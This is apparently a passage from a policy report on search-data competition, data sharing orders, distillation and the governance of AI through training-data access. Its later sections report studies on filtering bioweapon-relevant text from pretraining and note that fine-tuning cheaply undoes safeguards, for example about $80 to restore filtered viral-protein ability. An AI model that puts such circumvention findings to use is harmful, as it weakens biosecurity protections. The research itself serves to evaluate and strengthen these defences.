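| 1,000 | 22.8% | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 24.8% | 2.0 points |

The returns to more data diminish steeply but never reach zero. Each tenfold increase adds between one and two points but takes ten times as many searches as the one before. An extra search adds about 0.15 points between the first search and the tenth, but only about 0.0002 points, nearly 700 times less, between the thousandth and the ten-thousandth.

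Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the average click rate on Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. Whether that would win Bing any users depends on how much users care about quality, which the team tested in an experiment with 2,354 Americans. They offered one group of Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. A third of those who switched chose to stay with Bing after the payments ended, many because it was better than they had expected. For some, the researchers secretly made Bing worse by reversing the order of its results. Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as nine points.

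The researchers combined the experiment with the learning curve to predict how different policies would change the American desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | 1 cent |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | 7 cents |
| Bing becomes the default everywhere | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
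| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | 6 cents |

Sharing data has almost no effect, because better data improves the results only slightly and better results attract few users. Britain's competition authority argued in 2020 that giving users more choice would not work until rivals had enough search data to improve. The experiment suggests that rivals mainly need more people to try them.

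The researchers call the data-sharing estimate more speculative than the rest of their findings. It is based only on new search terms and excludes phones. They disclose that three of them once worked at Microsoft Research and that a fourth has done litigation consulting for Google. Two earlier studies they cite found gains of similar size. One estimated that going from 300 to 1,900 searches adds about two points, compared with 1.5 under the researchers' formula.

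A bigger reservation is that Bing is a poor stand-in for a newcomer, because it already has a great deal of data. By the same formula, a search engine with 1% of Bing's searches would have a click rate of about 20%, and Google's data would raise that by nearly five points, compared with 1.3 for Bing. Data sharing might therefore do little for the second-largest search engine and still help a startup build a usable one. The startup would then have the same difficulty as Bing in getting people to try it.

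### From search engines to AI models

Returns to pretraining text also diminish, and faster than returns to search data. Under the 2022 scaling law, a developer with 3 trillion tokens has a text penalty about 0.063 higher than one with 30 trillion. If both collect ten times as much text, the difference falls to about 0.033. The gap roughly halves each time both developers' data grows tenfold, whereas a search rival with a tenth of the data never closes the gap. A lead in general text should therefore matter less over time.

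Interaction logs might behave more like search data, but nobody has published a learning curve for them. More than 38.7% of Bing's searches are for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year, so Bing has little evidence about each. A language model can apply what it learned from one question to another, so it may need fewer records of each question. But a log of an agent working for an hour contains far more information than a click, and the value of additional logs may fall more slowly.

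The finding about defaults probably applies to AI assistants better than the estimate of the value of data does. Phones come with an assistant built in, and people who never try a rival can't learn that they would like it. Chatbots also depend directly on search when they look up recent facts, so a chatbot with poor search results will give poor answers however good its model is.

### The American order

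A federal court in Washington ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered the company to give "qualified competitors" part of its index of web pages and some of its records of how users respond to results, but no advertising data. To qualify, a competitor must meet security standards and show that it intends to compete in search. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let the company keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine.

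Both sides have appealed. Government lawyers want the appeals court to keep the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the finding overturned, arguing in its October brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

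Meanwhile, Google disagrees with the Justice Department and the states about how to carry out the existing order. Google told the trial court in October that they were demanding more than the judge had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The details are still in dispute more than a year after the ruling, so the order has had little chance to change the market.

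Critics wanted stronger remedies. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that judges in the search case and a separate advertising case found that Google broke the law but left it with its "competitive weapons". He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports part of his case, since defaults move far more users than data does. It also shows a drawback of the payment ban the government is now seeking. If the ban made Bing the default everywhere, Google's share would fall to half, but many people would be left with a search engine they like less.

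### The European order

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to open parts of their business to rivals. Under Article 6(11), Google must offer other search engines, on fair terms, anonymised data on what people search for, see and click.

Google began selling such a dataset in March 2024, and almost nobody bought it. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, attributes the lack of buyers to Google's privacy filter. Google included a search term only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had entered exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This protects privacy, because a rare search can identify the person who made it, but it removed between 90% and 100% of distinct search terms. By the Bing formula, the first 30 searches for a term improve its results about as much as the next 500, so the missing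 records were the ones a small search engine needed most.

After two years of talks, the European Commission set the terms itself on 16 July 2026. The table compares them with Google's original offer, using Rijo's account and the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

| | Google's offer | The Commission's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Search engines, but not AI chatbots | Search engines, and chatbots that search the web |
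| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as Google's own where feasible, but at least seven days old |
| Location | Country | Small region |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | Based on the value of the data | Google's extra costs plus a reasonable return |

The Commission replaced Google's 30-user rule with several safeguards:

- Google removes account names, internet addresses and exact times, so that a buyer can't readily link one person's searches.
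- It drops very long searches and those with rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses.
- It makes the remaining details vaguer until each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group has at least 29,000 people.
- Buyers keep the data separate from everything else they hold, and may not pass it on or try to identify anyone.
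- An independent auditor checks each buyer before it gets the data, again within six months and then every year.

Buyers also need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They must have run a search service there for two years or, if newer, have raised more than €50 million. These conditions keep out careless buyers, but also the smallest startups, which would benefit most from the data.

The most important condition for AI is that the Commission lets buyers use the data only to improve search and forbids them to train general-purpose AI models on it. A chatbot developer could use Google's data to find better pages for its chatbot to read, but not to make the underlying model more capable. The order therefore addresses Google's lead in search, and at most prevents that lead from extending to chatbots.

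Google appealed on 29 September. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said that handing over people's searches without adequate safeguards "would cause irreversible harm to user privacy", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026). The company also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order during the appeal, according to Shahid's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The privacy concern is serious, since people search for things they would tell nobody about, but Google also has a commercial interest in raising it. The Commission will review the safeguards every two years and can reopen the decision if outside tests show that buyers could identify people.

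Sharing starts in January 2027 unless the court intervenes, so its effect on competition cannot be seen yet. On the same day as the search order, the Commission required Google to open Android to rival assistants from July 2027. Users will be able to start their preferred assistant by voice and have it act in their apps, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If the lesson from Bing holds for assistants, the Android order may help Google's AI competitors more than the search data does.

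Neither order covers the content that Google can use to train its models. In December 2025 the Commission opened a separate antitrust investigation into Google's use of such content. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles for AI answers in its search results without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search. It is also examining YouTube, which requires people who upload videos to let Google use them for AI training but bars other developers from doing the same.

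YouTube could matter more than search logs for model training if video adds as much to the stock of public data as Epoch AI thinks it might.

### Distillation as a leak

A company can keep its data private and still lose much of the benefit by selling access to a model trained on it. A rival can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. The models trained on Delphi-2M's synthetic patients and on SmolLM2's rewrites show that learning from another model's output can work.

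American laboratories say that Chinese competitors train on their models' outputs on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Such an operation would be cheap, at about $480,000 if each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15. The same money would buy only 2,400 expert-written tasks at $200 each, the bottom of the market. The collection would total about 32 billion tokens, a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. Distillation on this scale can teach a model how to reason or use tools, but it can't replace pretraining.

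DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, it said that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. That is plausible, given how much model-written text is on the web. DeepSeek's report on V4 doesn't confirm that the company trained on American models' answers. The accusers have the account records but haven't published enough of them for outsiders to check their claims, and they have a commercial interest in tighter restrictions on Chinese rivals.

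The gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones has stayed small. In April 2026, DeepSeek put it at three to six months for reasoning. But when progress speeds up, the same gap in months means a larger difference in ability. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model three to six months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a half as long.

Published methods, public data and paid experts also help followers catch up, so a small gap doesn't prove distillation. Microsoft AI chose not to use distillation and still built a model competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If its engineers are right that distillation weakens later reinforcement learning, it is more useful for following a leader closely than for overtaking one.

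Laboratories can slow distillation by banning suspicious accounts, hiding a model's full reasoning or making it less helpful for building competing models, as Anthropic has done with Claude. Distillation also transfers only what a model has already learned, not the new user reactions that Cursor depends on.

### A barrier to entry or a minor cost

The European Commission argues that Google's share of more than 90% of search gives it user data that nobody else can collect, that Google uses this data to improve its results, and that the better results protect its share. On its page about the search order, the Commission calls the lack of search data at scale a "major barrier" to innovation by others. The argument that data is a barrier is strongest where the records come only from running a popular service and the owner won't sell them.

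Google has long argued that the value of extra search data falls quickly, and the Bing estimates are largely consistent with this. For general AI models, money also seems to matter more than data. Developers spend several times as much on computing as on made-to-order data. A company with enough money can license text, hire experts and generate rewrites. Anthropic owns no search engine, video site or social network, yet its models are among the strongest.

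Spending is an incomplete guide, however, because it counts only data that someone was willing to sell. Until Google had to offer its click records, no one could buy them at any price, so they did not show up in spending figures. The better test is whether a rival can reach the same quality without the data. Developers of general models have done so repeatedly, whereas ROSS relied on a competitor's headnotes to train its legal search engine.

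## Trials of data access as a means of governing AI

The European search order requires Google to share data so that rivals can compete. Governments could also withhold data to limit what AI models can do. Researchers have tried this on a small scale, mostly by keeping information about dangerous biology out of training data.

### What makes an input governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rate each input to AI by how easily officials can detect it, measure it and keep it from someone, and by how few suppliers control it. Computing power scores high on all four. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, and only about 140 centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Officials can count the chips, the owner can shut a user out, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most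 of the advanced ones.

Data scores low on detection and concentration, and medium on the other two. Its main weakness is that once someone has downloaded a file, they can pass it on at almost no cost, even if the original site deletes it.

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, accept that data is easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise. They still consider it a neglected means of control, and put forward five measures:

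- People who produce data plant unique strings in it, called canary tokens. A model that can complete such a string has probably trained on the data.
- Developers filter dangerous material out of their training collections.
- Developers and data vendors report what their datasets contain.
- Both protect their datasets, and the programs that generate data, against theft.
- Vendors check who their customers are, as banks do.

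One argument for governing AI through data is that rules based on computing power or model size miss small models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that a modest model trained on the right data may be more dangerous than a large one trained on ordinary text, so the view that the largest models drive the risk is outdated. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that controls on data and computing power should be used together. Monitoring computing power can reveal that a company trained a model, but not what data it used.

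Sastry and colleagues give all data a single rating, but the kinds of supply differ a good deal. The table applies their four tests to each kind. The ratings below the first row are rough judgements based on how each market works.

| Supply | Can officials detect its use? | Can someone withhold it? | Can officials measure it? | Do few hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, for comparison | High | High | High | High |
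| Public web text | Low | Low, because old copies circulate | Medium | Low |
| Books | Low | Low, because anyone can buy a copy | Medium | Low |
| Model-written text | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Made-to-order tasks | Medium, because contracts leave records | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Interaction logs | Low | High, but only by the company that holds them | High | High |
| Health and telecom records | Medium | High | High | Medium |
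| New laboratory data on dangerous viruses | Medium | High until publication | High | Medium |

Governing AI through data access works worst for the data that matters most to general models. Pretraining mainly uses web text, books and rewritten text, which a government could hardly take away from anyone. Interaction logs are easy to keep from rivals, but the company that holds them is often the lab a government would want to restrain, and outsiders can't see whether it trains on them.

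Made-to-order tasks are a more promising target for regulation than their ratings suggest. A few suppliers serve most of the leading laboratories, so requiring them to check their customers would cover much of the market. American officials might want to know, for example, whether Surge sells to Chinese developers, as Kourabi and Patel believe. But the experts who write the tasks could still write similar ones for other customers, as they can under exclusive contracts.

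Health records and virus data pass more of the tests. Health records haven't been shown to make general models stronger, so withholding them would do little to slow frontier AI. Withholding virus data has a narrower aim, to prevent a model from learning one dangerous skill, and several teams have tested whether that is possible.

### Removing hazardous text before training

Developers normally make a model safe after pretraining, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. If the model's parameters are free to download, anyone can undo this with a little fine-tuning (further training), because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model never trained on dangerous material would be harder to make unsafe.

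The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, built a two-stage filter. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the total. A small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. The strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged. The looser version used the classifier in the last stage of training, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

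The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless topics. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they also scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them.

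In the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. When the team fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, they held up for as many as 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. When a prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it, so filtering can't keep harmful information from a model that searches the web. A method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful topics blocked this, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The models were also weaker than others of their size, and the tests measured only knowledge on multiple-choice questions, not the ability to carry out laboratory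 work.

Their findings suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. When the team went further and trained models on deliberately false biology, the models often ended up with more knowledge of the real subject. The researchers suspect the fake documents still taught the models to recognise the topic well enough to guess.

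### Mixed results at the laboratories

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this cut the model's accuracy above chance by a third. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge didn't drop significantly.

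That is a smaller effect than EleutherAI's, though the unfiltered model scored close to chance, so the filter had little room to lower the score. The experiment also showed how hard it is to define harmful text. A prompted Claude model was the best classifier on artificial examples, but when the team used it as a second check on real training documents, the filtered model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter.

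Filtering may become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, because small models learn too little about weapons to test. The filter removed individual tokens, so a history article with one paragraph on surgery would lose only that paragraph. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps widened with model size, because an unfiltered model learns more medicine as it grows, while a filtered one has little medical text to learn from.

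Frontier models are far larger, and a capable enough model might work out the missing facts from related ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. However, broad filters also remove the science most useful to developers.

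Anthropic has since decided against relying on the method for chemical and biological weapons, according to Jerry Wei, who works on the company's safeguards. He wrote that removing only very specific information had little effect, and that removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful to scientists. He also expects models to depend less on memorized information as they get better at looking things up. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic's attempt with the published ones.

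Other laboratories disclose as little. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from a model it released for download in 2025. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the laboratories are "incredibly secretive" about such work, partly because of competition and copyright. *Open Technical Problems* says developers' reports often omit how much data they filtered. A regulator trying to require filtering would have no agreed standard to enforce.

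Filtering also removes knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative from the company AE Studio. During training, only a separate group of neurons learns from text on a sensitive subject such as virology, and the developer can later delete that group. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. The method worked as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic hasn't used it in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

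### When the removed data is easy to get

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested how long the effects of filtering training data last in protein models, which are much smaller than chatbots and usually free to download. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data.

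They then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on protein function. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On other proteins, the two versions improved equally. Most of the performance loss from filtering was in one viral family, the retroviruses, while performance on some other families was almost unchanged.

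The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins it had removed. About $80 of computing restored the lost ability, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had the right text.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data is worth much more if that material is also hard to obtain. WMDP's datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data may be the main obstacle for an attacker. Truly dangerous material should be harder still to assemble. For this kind of misuse, data is easier to control than computing power, which reverses the usual ranking. No official would notice $80 of rented computing, while a laboratory's unpublished measurements are in a known place with a known owner.

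### Tiered access to dangerous biological data

Biologists normally publish their data for anyone to use. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose limiting access to a small part of it. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
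| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of who downloads what |
| 2 | Data on how animal viruses with pandemic potential change hosts, survive outdoors or escape detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| 3 | Data on what makes viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment in people | Approval of each use, inside a secure facility |
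| 4 | Data on variants that are worse than the natural virus, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

The secure facilities would be trusted research environments, which health researchers already use. A scientist sends in code, the code runs on the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. For the highest levels, the facility could also refuse to release any model trained there.

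The proposed rules would apply only to new data. A lead scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would check that classification by a fixed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. Unlike most American research rules, these would also bind companies and scientists who take no government money.

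*BioTIER* (2026), which describes a test of when models should refuse biology questions, applies a similar approach to the models themselves. It recommends removing the most dangerous content from training data and giving verified scientists access to a second category under their institutions' supervision. Nobody has yet used such verification systematically for AI.

Open data speeds up research and lets others check it, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that any restriction has drawbacks. They warn that the committees at the US National Institutes of Health that screen requests for human genetic data can take months, that some applicants have found the decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Their proposal therefore includes deadlines, appeals to a neutral body and public money for the secure facilities, which small laboratories could not afford to build.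 It would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

Some objections from open science remain even with better procedures. The same measurements that show how a virus escapes immunity help vaccine designers, so delays in access can slow their work even when the committee approves a request. The levels are also based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than sequences alone, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If that works well enough, the scheme would restrict the wrong data. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, though agreeing on a list of restricted experiments is harder than endorsing the principle.

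The proposal's largest gap is that it doesn't cover existing data. Maiwald and colleagues took their proteins from a standard reference collection, and a rule for new data would leave all of them available. The proposal's value depends on whether the most dangerous measurements have yet to be made. That is plausible, because they need specialised laboratories and a lot of money, but nobody has measured it.

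### Rules already in force

No country has adopted anything like the five levels. The rules that exist concern disclosure, lawful sources and foreign buyers.

The EU's AI Act has required summaries of training content for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers use the Commission's template to report the main types of data, the most heavily crawled websites and the total size within broad bands. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, which probably explains why OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is so vague.

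The summaries have led developers to disclose sources they used to keep quiet, but have not closed off any kind of data. The Dublin audit found that many developers comply poorly. The summaries also omit which hazardous material a developer filtered out, which would be more useful for safety. Stricter European rules will soon cover AI in sensitive uses such as medicine. According to 姚, from 2027 developers will have to show that the training data for these systems is relevant, representative and traceable.

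*The Conscience Fallacy* notes that China requires developers to use training data from lawful sources. Like the European copyright exception, this requirement makes the origin of text a legal matter, though it doesn't restrict what the text is about.

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred companies from selling bulk sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, or to buyers those countries control. Data counts as bulk if it includes, for example, the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices or the health records of more than 10,000 people. Most other deals that give these parties access to the data, such as supplier contracts, are legal if the company meets security standards.

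The rule applies even when the seller has removed names or encrypted the data, so it would cover a database like Epic's Cosmos. It therefore protects the health and location records that are hardest to replace, but not public text, which Chinese developers have used to build models a few months behind the best American ones. The rule is meant to prevent espionage and blackmail, and it would do little to slow a rival's AI.

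### Governments that add to the supply

China is also trying to produce more data. In June 2026 its National Data Administration published a draft plan for validated datasets by 2028, according to *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026). The plan covers manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, finance, healthcare, education and newer fields such as robotics and self-driving cars. It includes text, images, audio and video, and aims to get datasets built and traded. In October the government announced a state-owned National Data Group, according to *Science and Technology Daily*.

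Chinese-language text is scarce on the open web. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English and 5% for Japanese. If that share applied to Epoch AI's estimate of the indexed web, Chinese pages would contain about 6.6 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 1.3 trillion would be good enough to train on. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The true amount could be quite different, because the 1.3% estimate counts websites, not words.

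Much of what Chinese people write is inside apps. Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin don't share data with outside developers, and that publishers have begun to ban AI training. Tencent and ByteDance, which own the two apps, both build AI models, so the shortage is worse for their competitors than for them.

A shortage of Chinese text evidently hasn't kept Chinese developers from building strong models. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinese web could supply on this estimate, and skills such as programming carry over between languages. The open web lacks knowledge specific to China, such as how its hospitals keep notes or its factories schedule repairs, and the plan's sector datasets are meant to fill that gap. The state has an advantage in building them because it owns many of the hospitals, power companies and railways that hold the records, though a target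 for 2028 is little indication of how good the datasets will be.

The EU's European Health Data Space, a law that took effect in 2025, will require hospitals and other holders to make many kinds of health data available for approved research from 2029. Permitted purposes include training algorithms. Users will work in secure facilities and take out only anonymous results, much as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data on viruses.

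Since 2019, US law has required federal agencies to publish their data in machine-readable form by default. A November 2025 executive order, the Genesis Mission, directs the Department of Energy to build a platform for training AI models on federal scientific datasets. These programmes mostly supply scientific and administrative records, so they should help specialised models more than chatbots. They also give governments some influence over AI without a ban, since an agency that grants access to valuable data can set conditions on the models trained with it.

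### Copies, substitutes and incumbents

Copying defeats any attempt to ration general text, but it is less of an obstacle for data that few people have ever held. The NHS and other health services have for years run secure facilities where researchers can use records without receiving a copy. These facilities have not yet hosted large AI training runs, and a single leak would be permanent.

A government could also combine controls on computing and data, as *The Conscience Fallacy* suggests, by requiring any developer with a large enough training run to keep records of its data. This would work for frontier models because officials can see the computing they need. It would not catch someone who fine-tunes a small protein model over a weekend.

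Substitutes for restricted data are a more serious problem. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data could undermine controls on both data and computing. A developer barred from using a collection of documents can often train on another model's rewrites of it, so a rule about sources would have to trace every rewrite to its origin. Laboratory measurements are harder to replace because a model can't observe how a virus behaves. It can only predict that behavior from earlier measurements, though such predictions are improving.

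Restrictions can protect companies that already have the data, just as websites' bans on crawling favour developers who crawled early. Large companies can also afford the lawyers, audits and secure facilities that access rules require.

The danger is smaller for narrow rules. Few companies' profits depend on level 4 virus data, and a publicly funded facility open to every qualified laboratory would give newcomers the same access as established firms. But requiring a licence for all training data would put nearly every small developer and university at a disadvantage, while costing the leading laboratories a small fraction of what they spend on chips.
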